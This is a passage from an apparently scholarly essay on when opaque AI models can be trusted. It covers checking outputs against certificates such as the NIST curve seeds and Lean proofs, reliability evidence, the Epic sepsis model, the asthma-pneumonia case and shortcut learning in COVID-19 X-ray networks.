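Software projects have run into this limit. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, a post by the security company AISLE, reports that the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, cancelled their rewards for bug reports because they received so much AI-generated spam. Maintainers can check a bug report, but presumably so few of these were right that checking them all was no longer worth the effort. AISLE, which has its own AI system to promote, says it reported five genuine flaws to the same project.

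Real checks also go wrong. Let *a* be the probability that the person accepts a wrong answer and *b* the probability that they reject a right one. After every rejection, they solve the case alone. The team can then be right in three ways, by accepting a right answer, by rejecting a right answer and finding it again, or by rejecting a wrong answer and correcting it:

accuracy = *p*(1 − *b*) + *pbh* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*h*.

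Subtracting *p*, the accuracy of the model alone, shows that checking helps only if

(1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*h* > *pb*(1 − *h*).

The left side is the share of cases in which the person corrects the model, and the right side is the share in which the person replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

Consider a model that is right 99% of the time and a person who is right 60% of the time and catches 80% of the model's errors, so that *a* = 0.2. In 10,000 cases the model makes 100 errors. The person catches 80 of them and corrects 48. The result then depends on how often the person rejects right answers:

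| Right answers rejected (*b*) | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48 | 0 | 99.5% |
| 1% | 48 | 40 | 99.1% |
| 2% | 48 | 79 | 98.7% |
| 5% | 48 | 198 | 97.5% |

The break-even value of *b* is about 1.2%. Above that, the person would do better to accept everything, even though they catch four errors in five. The limit is lower for more accurate models. For the same person, it is 51% with a model that is right 70% of the time and 0.12% with one that is right 99.9% of the time.

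With a weak model, accepting wrong answers is the greater danger. The team beats the person alone only if *p*(1 − *b*)(1 − *h*) > (1 − *p*)*ah*. Even if Avery never rejects a right answer, Avery must accept fewer than 2.8% of the program's wrong answers for the team to do better.

These limits are probably too generous, because they assume independence. Cases that are hard for the model are often hard for the person too, and someone who has just rejected the right answer is unlikely to reach it after reconsidering. If they never do, the limit of 1.2% drops to about 0.5%. Certificates are valuable because a careful user who traces a path or checks a list of links can bring both *a* and *b* close to zero.

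### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

A recent example from cryptography comes close to the ideal. Many secure web connections rely on elliptic curves that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. A formula derives part of each curve from a number called a seed. As Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts, the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. Some people suspected the agency of picking seeds that gave the curves a secret weakness. The best available explanation was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence about a pay rise.

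In October 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its internal Claude models had found the real source of the seeds. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), the model took less than half an hour and had no hints. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock.

The certificate for each seed consists of two numbers. For the curve P-256, they are 871696354 and 1,842. The first is how a computer clock records 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. To check them, a programmer starts the generator with the first number, divides its output into blocks of 20 bytes and compares the 1,842nd block with the published seed. All 160 bits match, as news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* notes. The generator works with 48-bit numbers, so it can produce at most 2⁴⁸ different blocks out of 2¹⁶⁰ possible ones. The chance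 that an unrelated seed would be among them is about 1 in 5 × 10³³.

In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Filippo Valsorda (2026), the cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer, describes writing his own version of the procedure to verify the claim. He did not need to know anything about Claude to do this. According to Infobae, Claude wrote a program that tested 34 combinations of 1990s generators, noticed that certain bits in several seeds were always zero, and then reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backwards. The seeds would still match even if every detail of that account were wrong.

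A match shows where the seeds came from, but not that the curves are safe, which Valsorda argues separately. In 2017 two cryptographers described a way to plant a weakness that could have worked if the NSA had been free to choose among about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Even if the agency could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after each, it would have had only about 2³⁰ choices. Valsorda concludes that this rules out the technique. A reader has to follow that argument to judge whether the curves are safe, because rerunning the generator only confirms the seeds' origin. Valsorda also found no good explanation for why about half of the suitable candidates never appeared in the standard.

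Checking that an answer is correct also reveals little about what produced it. Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator* reports that a researcher won one bitcoin for recovering a 15-bit cryptographic key with a quantum computer. The key was correct, but the program still recovered it when another researcher, Yuval Adam, replaced the quantum computer with random numbers from a laptop. An ordinary computer was testing guesses until one fitted, and a 15-bit key has only about 33,000 possible values. The correct key was therefore not evidence that the quantum computer worked, and it gave no reason to trust the quantum computer's output on a problem where the answer could not be checked.

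### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, the certificate is a proof, though a long one can take people months to check. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write a statement and its proof in full detail. A small core program checks that every step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, until then a central conjecture in computer science (The New York Times, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, 2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables can satisfy a list of three-part conditions. Under the hypothesis, there is a fixed number δ greater than zero such that every method needs at least about 2^(δ*n*) steps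 on the hardest puzzles. The refutation came with a proof that Lean had checked, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

Someone who accepts the result on this basis can skip the proof, but still has to read the statement. Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, and cannot check that the statement expresses what its author meant. Compare these two sentences:

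- There is one program that quickly gives the right answer to every 3-SAT puzzle.
- For every 3-SAT puzzle, there is a program that quickly gives the right answer.

A proof of the first sentence would astonish computer scientists. The second is trivial because, for any given puzzle, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is right. An author who put the quantifiers in the wrong order could get a valid Lean proof of the second sentence and announce it as a proof of the first.

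The reader also has to check the definitions. A statement about a program's speed means little if the definition of "step" lets the program do unlimited work in a single step. The author may also have assumed something that needed proof, but this is easy to spot because Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on. These checks take expertise, but for many theorems the statement and its definitions are far shorter than the proof.

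Mathematicians may still want to know why a result is true after its proof has been checked. Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days.

The result also affects Fok and Weld's analogy. They wrote in 2023 that solving problems like graph colouring "likely takes exponential time", which the refutation shows is too pessimistic for 3-SAT and three-colouring. It does not give a fast method for either problem. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open, so checking a colouring is still far easier than finding one by any known method.

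Many certificates leave more to human judgement than a proof does. For example, Anthropic sends some of the software flaws its models find to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the problem, which shows that the program misbehaves, and then judges whether the behaviour is a security bug and how serious it is.

### Discovery and justification

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), the philosopher Eamon Duede gives a more general reason why an opaque model can be a respectable source of knowledge. He draws on an old distinction between how scientists come up with an idea and how they justify it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but experiments support the resulting theory, so nobody rejects it because dreams are unreliable. Duede argues that neural networks often play the same role as the dream. Their opacity would matter if scientists offered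 a network's output as the justification, but it does no harm when they use the output only to decide what to investigate.

One of his cases comes from the study of knots. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues trained a neural network to predict one property of a knot, called its signature, from measurements of its geometry. The network did much better than chance, which suggested a connection between the two that mathematicians had not known about. Feature attribution identified three of the measurements as the most important, and the mathematicians used them to guess a formula. The formula held up on several large datasets, but they then constructed knots for which it was false. They later proved a modified version.

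Nobody had to trust the network or the attribution, because the theorem has its own proof. That proof was necessary because the false formula had agreed with a great deal of data and was still wrong.

Duede's argument applies only where a result can be justified independently of the model. When a model estimates that a prisoner has a 30% chance of being arrested again, the estimate is itself the finding, and the court has no proof or experiment to rely on instead. Neither an arrest nor a year without one would show that the estimate was wrong. Fok and Weld make a similar point with two loan applications that are identical in every recorded respect, although one borrower repays and the other defaults. No check on the applications could have shown which borrower would default.

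Diagnosis lies in between. If a model marks a suspicious spot on a scan, a biopsy can often show whether the spot is cancer, and the doctor is spared the search. If the model marks nothing, the doctor has no spot to biopsy and cannot check the result that way. For many other diagnoses, the confirming test is the one the doctor would have ordered anyway, so *c* is close to *s* and checking the model's answer saves almost no work. A US rule on medical software nevertheless depends partly on whether clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

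When people can't check a model's output, Fok and Weld advise them to rely on whichever they expect to do better, themselves or the model. They call this "strategy-graded reliance" because they judge the policy rather than the outcome of a single case. If a person has been right 60% of the time and a model 99.999% of the time, the person should accept the model's output when unsure, even though it will occasionally be wrong. People can form this expectation from past performance alone, without an explanation, but a team that always defers to the model can never do better than the model.

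## The view that tested reliability is enough

Someone who relies on a model because of its record needs neither a readable model nor a checkable output. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have always relied on treatments in the same way. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than fifty years, though its mechanism is still uncertain. The evidence for both drugs was that patients got better.

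### Treatments that worked before anyone could explain them

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers can explain why a bridge will carry its load because they know nearly all the relevant causes. Doctors rarely know so much, and London thinks their theories of disease are often less dependable than the trials that test them. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this plausible theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. More of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

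London argues that when causal knowledge is this poor, doctors who choose a less accurate model because they can understand it put patients at risk for little benefit. He calls a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice".

London also reads the asthma case differently from most writers. The pneumonia model predicted deaths under standard care, so a hospital could have used it to find patients who needed more than standard care. But nobody had shown that it could rank patients by how badly they needed treatment in the first place. London concludes that regulators should approve a model for a stated task, much as they approve a drug for a stated condition. That is sensible, though someone still has to notice that predicting deaths under standard care is a different task from ranking patients by their need for treatment.

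*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls this a consistency argument, because people would judge models by the same evidence as other medical interventions. That standard is demanding. A good drug trial assigns patients to treatments at random and measures how they fare, whereas many tests of models only compare outputs with old records. London accepts that the standard is demanding. He wants trials that compare a model with standard care before hospitals deploy it, and regular audits afterwards.

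Like Lipton, the philosopher Maya Krishnan finds no precise meaning in "interpretability". In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that people usually want it for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. An auditor worried about discrimination, for instance, can compare a model's error rates across groups without interpreting the model. She objects that people who call for interpretability treat one possible solution as if it were the problem, which discourages the search for other solutions.

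### What a clean test can establish

Suppose a hospital runs a model on *n* cases with known answers, and the model makes no mistakes. Its true error rate may still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To bound the error rate at 0.1%, the hospital therefore needs 3,000 clean cases. A model with a true error rate of 0.1% or more would pass that test at most one time in twenty. If the model makes a few errors, the hospital can still reach the same bound with a longer test:

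| Errors in the test | Cases needed for an upper bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

The bound applies only to the average across all patients. If 2% of the 3,000 patients have a rare condition, that group has only 60 patients, and its bound is 3/60, or 5%. The bound also assumes that the cases are independent, and 3,000 scans of 300 patients provide less evidence than one scan each of 3,000 patients.

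The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones. The hospital cannot check this by adding more cases from the same source.

### The Epic sepsis model

That assumption failed in the well-known case of a sepsis model offered by Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals. The model scored patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic had developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

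In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, an independent test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the model's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays, and about one alert in eight was correct. It still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%.

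Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. The two tests also defined sepsis differently, so the change of hospital may explain only part of the gap. In 2022 Epic released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records first. In 2024 another Michigan team, Fahad Kamran and colleagues, reported that the original model did little better than chance when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture. Some of its apparent accuracy had probably come from data that reflected what doctors already suspected.

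The case partly supports London. The model was a logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum of a patient's features, so complexity did not cause the failure. Epic kept the details private, and outsiders exposed the weakness by testing the outputs, but only after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model.

### What else reliability could rest on

A defender of reliability can reply that a good score on the developer's own data was never enough. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) sets out a fuller theory, computational reliabilism, which builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but if a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's is likely to be good too.

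Durán and Formanek were writing about computer simulations, which have far too many steps for anyone to survey. They look for evidence of reliability outside the computation, in four places:

- Verification and validation: verification shows that the program solves its mathematical model correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis: researchers build several quite different models and see which results they share. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individuals and one of whole populations, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although they differed by 5% to 10% on how many people it would affect.
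- A history of successes and failures with the techniques that went into the program.
- Expert knowledge: specialists choose the assumptions and judge whether the results fall in a believable range. Durán and Formanek consider this a weak source by itself.

The theory later spread to medicine and machine learning. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) adds an argument against relying on post-hoc explanations. If a second program explains the first, someone has to show that the second program is right, and it may be just as opaque. This is a good reason to distrust an unverified heat map, but it does not apply to Rudin's proposal to use models that need no second program to explain them.

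Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, groups the evidence under three headings: technical performance, the use of established scientific knowledge, and open debate and testing by the relevant communities. He denies that accuracy alone can justify belief. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals, and it reached an AUC of 0.95. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán objects that criminality depends on laws and social conditions, so a person's face cannot justify the belief that they are a criminal, however well the network scores.

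With this argument, Durán gives up the simple claim that a good test record is enough. Someone must also compare the model with established knowledge of the subject, which is close to the view that descends from Swartout. Durán also leaves open how to weigh the kinds of evidence when they conflict. Oh and Jin (2026) point out in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a well-supported model may not work the way the world does.

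### Errors that an average cannot locate

A model that is right 95% of the time is wrong about 500 of 10,000 patients, and a doctor who knows only its average accuracy cannot tell which 500. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, concede that a doctor cannot use measures of past performance to decide whom to trust about the patient at hand. They ask instead whether the patient has good reason to accept the joint judgement of doctor and model. To answer that, they want evidence about the whole procedure, including its error rates for subgroups, when the model should abstain, and the level of uncertainty at which a person must review the case.

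Letting a model abstain when its confidence is low can avoid many of its errors. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time on 9,000 patients for whom it reports high confidence, and 59% of the time on the other 1,000. If the hospital sends those 1,000 to a doctor, it avoids relying on 410 of the model's 500 errors, although the doctor will make some too. The other 90 errors are still among the 9,000 high-confidence cases, and nothing identifies them.

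Some errors are also too serious for a good overall record to offset. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that a program with an excellent record can stop counting as reliable after a single grave mistake, such as placing an innocent person at the scene of a crime. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) addresses this challenge and discusses the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software included code that had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket flew differently, and a value for its horizontal velocity became too large for the space the code allowed.

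Durán replies that such errors occur when one of the supports for reliability is missing or defective. In this case, engineers had not adequately checked the old code against the new flight path. He wants people to suspend or revise their judgement of a program when they find such a gap, even if no error has occurred. This seems right, but gaps are much easier to find after an accident. Testing alone is a poor safeguard against very rare disasters, because showing that an error rate is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 test cases without an error.

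### What a refused applicant can do with an error rate

A bank that tells a refused applicant that its model is right 95% of the time gives them nothing to contest. The bank may not know the true figure, since it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Durán and Jongsma accept part of this objection, holding that reliability can justify believing an output but that acting on it takes further deliberation about what is desirable. A defender could also ask, as Krishnan does, what the applicant needs the reason for. The bank could show applicants the data it holds on them, let them correct it and have a person reconsider the case, without explaining how the model works. An applicant could then catch a mistyped income, but would not learn that a guarantor would have changed the outcome, which they could learn from the two-question loan tree. A reliability figure is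 a poor substitute for that information, whatever the law requires.

The objection is weaker when a professional reviews the model's output and makes the decision. A 2025 review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not for rejecting all medical AI that lacks explanations.

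### Keeping watch after deployment

Durán accepts that a program may be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. IBM promoted Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, by citing its results in the United States. Journalists later reported that IBM had exaggerated those results. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of the program's recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement.

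Ferrario and colleagues therefore treat monitoring as part of reliability. They want institutions to track performance, report incidents, record every update and test again when conditions change. Alvarado's *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024) criticises the theory as a basis for trusting machine learning. Ferrario and colleagues report one of his concerns, that people have trouble diagnosing a failure from outside the system, and reply that monitoring can make failures detectable. They add that access to a model's internal workings is one useful but often optional kind of evidence.

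Monitoring can be slow, however. Suppose a hospital learns the true answer in 100 cases a month, and the model's error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, so the expected number of errors rises from one a month to two. Even at the old rate, the hospital would see two or more errors in about one month in four, so it could take most of a year to be reasonably sure that the error rate had risen.

### The standard that human experts meet

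London's other main argument is that critics hold machines to a standard that doctors do not meet. Doctors routinely adjust treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses, using judgement they cannot fully explain, and equally qualified doctors may disagree about the same facts. The reasons they do give may be rationalisations after the event. Researchers can at least test a program on thousands of cases and gradually improve it.

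This is a fair reply to anyone who would ban a model just because nobody can follow its computation, but it gives weaker support to the claim that a reliability figure can replace a conversation with an expert. A colleague can question a doctor's reasons, even if they are imperfect, and can mention a fact that the records left out. A model's mistake about asthma can also harm more patients than a doctor's, because the model can repeat it in every hospital that uses it.

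London wants well-designed studies that give people and programs the same task and measure how accurate and reliable each is. He does not assume that the programs will do better.

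## The view that a complex network must be checked against knowledge of its domain

Durán's objection to the network that sorted faces into criminals and non-criminals was based on what people know about crime, not on the network's test results. A doctor who can neither follow a network's arithmetic nor confirm its diagnosis directly can likewise check whether its behaviour fits medical knowledge. For example, the diagnosis should change if the lungs change, but not if only the lettering on the film changes.

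Gambhir and colleagues think that a model which nobody can even partly understand or test against existing knowledge has little or no scientific value. Physicists sometimes train a network to imitate a slow simulation. In their view, physicists need not follow the network's computation, but should compare its behaviour with known physics in limiting cases to learn where the network works and where it fails. This comparison requires some understanding of the network, because physicists must identify a behaviour before they can compare it with physics.

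### An advisor derived from medical knowledge

The idea goes back to Swartout and the digitalis program. When a patient had high blood calcium, the old version of the program could print that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75, but not why it had done so.

Swartout's replacement, XPLAIN, started from two bodies of knowledge. The first was a domain model containing facts, for example that low potassium, high calcium and digitalis itself all make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a deadly rhythm called ventricular fibrillation. The second was a set of methods called "domain principles", one of which was to look for any finding that adds to a drug's dangerous effects and give less of the drug if the patient has it.

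An automatic programmer searched the domain model for findings that fitted this principle. It found two, low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a rule to lower the dose for each. It also recorded these steps, so a doctor who typed "why?" when the program prompted for the potassium level got the causal chain from potassium to fibrillation.

When a programmer derived a system's advice from a domain model, the advice could not conflict with that model. A neural network gets its parameters from past cases, so someone has to compare its advice with the domain model after training, and the two may disagree.

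### From expectations to a verdict

The check has three steps:

1. Work out from the domain model how a sound model should behave.
2. Test whether the network behaves that way.
3. If it does not, find out what is at fault.

The expectations can take several forms. These examples are illustrative:

| Expectation | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone effect (the output moves in only one direction) | Above 40°C, a higher fever should not lower the predicted risk of death | Raise the temperature in a patient's record and leave the rest alone |
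| Invariance (the output stays the same) | A diagnosis should not depend on the style of the letter that marks the patient's left side | Swap the letter for one in another style |
| Conservation law | A simulated collision in a closed system should not create energy | Add up the energy before and after |
| Relevant region | Evidence of pneumonia should lie in the lungs | Cover the lungs and see whether the diagnosis survives |

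All these tests use only inputs and outputs, so they work on a model whose internal workings nobody can interpret. Other tests check attributions, such as whether a heat map is bright over the lungs, or look inside the network for a feature that responds to fluid in the chest. These tests assume that the heat map or the feature's label describes the network correctly, which is disputed.

Suppose a heat map for a pneumonia diagnosis is brightest in an empty corner of the X-ray. An engineer can edit the corner and run the network again. If the output barely changes, the explanation is probably wrong. If the output changes a lot, the network is flawed, because it depends on a part of the image that shows none of the patient. A bright patch over the heart would be harder to judge, because the network might have found a sign of disease that doctors don't know about, in which case the domain model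 is incomplete.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the large mid-1990s project that produced the pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk of death. The project aimed to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

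The team also tried a less accurate program that learned readable rules. One was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, prepared for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana recalls asking the doctors about this rule at the next project meeting. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real, because patients with asthma had probably gone straight into hospital, some into intensive care.

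The team inferred that the neural networks must have learned this rule too, since they were trained on the same data, but nobody found it in the networks. The team knew several ways to repair it, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthma patients, but decided not to use the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more aggressive care. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

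A better test score would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. A model therefore scored better if it predicted a low risk for asthma patients.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% had died. They fitted an additive model of the form

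log odds of death = β + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ).

Here β is a baseline, each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each *f*ⱼₖ covers a pair of features, such as age and cancer. The model has 46 features and ten pairs, so a doctor can view all of it in 56 graphs. For example, a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point to the total, and each point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the random forest's 0.846.

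The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Nobody had noticed the last two patterns in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, and proposed to investigate before editing those terms. They found a different kind of fault through the heart rate graph, which showed the same risk for all rates from 40 to 120. The data contained no values in that range, apparently because staff had recorded every normal rate as zero.

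Like London, Caruana thinks that whether the model is correct depends on its use. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, he called it a good model for health insurers but said it needed repair before anyone used it to choose treatment.

This check worked because the model was readable. Asthma appeared in a rule, and later in one of 56 graphs, so nobody had to suspect it beforehand. With a neural network, someone could have changed the asthma entry in patients' records and seen the predicted risk fall, but they would have had to think of asthma first. The case is therefore at least as good an argument for Rudin's view as for the view that people can check a network they cannot read. Even an additive model can be too large to inspect this way. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the model had more than 4,000 terms,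 and Caruana and colleagues looked at its predictions for three patients instead of going through every term.

### COVID-19 and the letters on the film

Networks that nobody could read provide a better test of the view. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined such networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Many of the teams had taken images of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering on the images, predicted the diagnosis.

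To reproduce the problem, DeGrave and colleagues combined 112,120 images without COVID-19 from a single US hospital with 408 positive images, which came from scientific papers and websites. They built another dataset from hospitals in the region of Valencia in Spain, expecting it to contain fewer shortcuts. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. DeGrave (2024) gives the results in his thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*:

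| Training images | AUC on new images from the same dataset | AUC on images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital, papers and websites | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing in one case and about 60% in the other.

DeGrave and colleagues then compared the networks' behaviour with what radiologists look for, mainly cloudiness in the lungs. Heat maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but they also highlighted the edges of the film and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Oh and Jin point out that the maps showed letters and lungs in the same way, and that only someone who knew about X-rays and where the images came from could tell that the letters were irrelevant.

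A heat map can be wrong, so they also edited the images. In one pair, they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative film. The network's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative film, but fell only to about 99% for the positive film. Swapping the letters had a significantly larger effect than swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size, which they did as a control. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the film also raised the predicted probability. Both experiments gave similar results when repeated on a random sample of films.

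Testing at new hospitals had already shown that something was wrong, and it required no knowledge of radiology. This counts against the strong claim that a complex network can only be judged by comparing it with a domain model. But such testing could not reveal every shortcut. In both datasets, infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently in some of the same ways, and a higher proportion of the infected patients were men. Networks can identify a patient's sex from an X-ray with an AUC above 0.94 even at new hospitals. A network could therefore use sex or position as a shortcut without its score falling at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

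Cropping the films to remove the letters did not improve results at new hospitals, probably because the networks could use other shortcuts instead. Results did improve when DeGrave and colleagues trained on positive and negative images taken from the same hospitals over the same period. The AUC on outside images rose from 0.70 to 0.80, even with about one-twentieth as many training images, though the heat maps still showed some dependence on irrelevant regions.

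### Why a failed check tells more than a passed one

Several of the teams that built the earlier COVID-19 networks had also looked at heat maps. DeGrave found that these teams typically published one to three heat maps and reported no shortcuts. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a network by Bassi and Attux whose heat maps matched the areas that radiologists consider important, but their experiments still showed signs of bias in the dataset.

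Such agreement is weak evidence, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a hospital has 200 models, of which 100 are sound and 100 rely on shortcuts. Sound models pass a heat-map check 90% of the time, and shortcut models pass it 60% of the time because many of them also use real signs of disease.

| Result | Sound models | Shortcut models | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 90 | 60 | 60% |
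| Fail | 10 | 40 | 20% |

Before the check, each model had a 50% chance of being sound. A pass raises that by only ten percentage points, while a fail lowers it by thirty. In general, if sound models pass with probability *s* and shortcut models with probability *q*, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is sound by *s*/*q*, and a fail multiplies them by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *q*). Here those factors are 1.5 and 0.25.

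Five passes would raise the chance to 88% if they were independent, but they rarely are. A shortcut model that passes on one film because the heat map covers the lungs will probably pass on the next film for the same reason.

A pass is stronger evidence when the check is harder. If only 5% of shortcut models could pass, and sound models still passed 90% of the time, a pass would raise the chance that a model is sound from 50% to 95%. Swapping the letters is a hard check for a network that relies on letters. A pass is therefore not always weaker evidence than a failure, but it is when the check is as easy to pass as a glance at a few heat maps.

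Some shortcuts would pass almost any check of whether a feature looks medically relevant. ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology* reports on a study of more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer. A model meant to detect mutations in a gene called BRAF might instead detect microsatellite instability, another abnormality that often occurs in the same tumours. A heat map could correctly highlight the tumour even though the prediction would be unreliable for a patient with only one of the two abnormalities.

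Like an average error rate, these probabilities concern the model and cannot show whether one output is right.

### Familiar errors and unfamiliar truths

People who check a model against what they know will tend to approve whatever looks familiar. The asthma rule stood out because it reversed the doctors' expectations. If better care had only made a large increase in risk look slight, the graph would have seemed about right and the doctors might not have noticed the error.

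Experts can also come up with an explanation for a surprising result after seeing it. The additive model showed small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that the jump at 67 might reflect retirement and changes in insurance, and that the jump at 86 might arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. They admitted that the jump at 86 might instead be an artefact of the model. The doctors also explained the asthma rule after seeing it, although their explanation was much better supported. Experts would find it harder to explain away a failure if they wrote down their expectations before looking at the model.

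The opposite danger is that the check will reject a true discovery. DeGrave describes networks that can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which is difficult for eye doctors. Others can predict a patient's race from X-rays and other scans, something he has never known a physician to do. Researchers looked for confounders that might explain the race predictions and found no clear answer. A check that accepted only features doctors already use would reject these networks, even though their predictions are accurate.

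How much a mismatch between a model and domain knowledge should count depends on how secure the knowledge is. A physicist can be confident that a model which creates energy from nothing is wrong, but a doctor should be less confident about a theory of disease, as the history of radical mastectomy shows. In medicine, a mismatch is often a reason to run another experiment before deciding whether the model or the theory is wrong.

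### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The evidence most damaging to this view concerns shortcuts that the person checking has not thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training images, so they knew which models were faulty. In one task, estimating bone age from X-rays of hands, they pasted a hospital tag onto the images in the pre-puberty class. They also used a pattern of stripes and a blurred background as shortcuts.

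To confirm that a model relied on the tag, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the output switched to "pre-puberty". They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if no planted signal had that effect more than 10% of the time.

They then compared three kinds of explanation:

- feature attributions, including heat maps;
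- concept activation, which measures how far an output depends on a concept that the user has specified, such as stripes;
- training-point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced an output.

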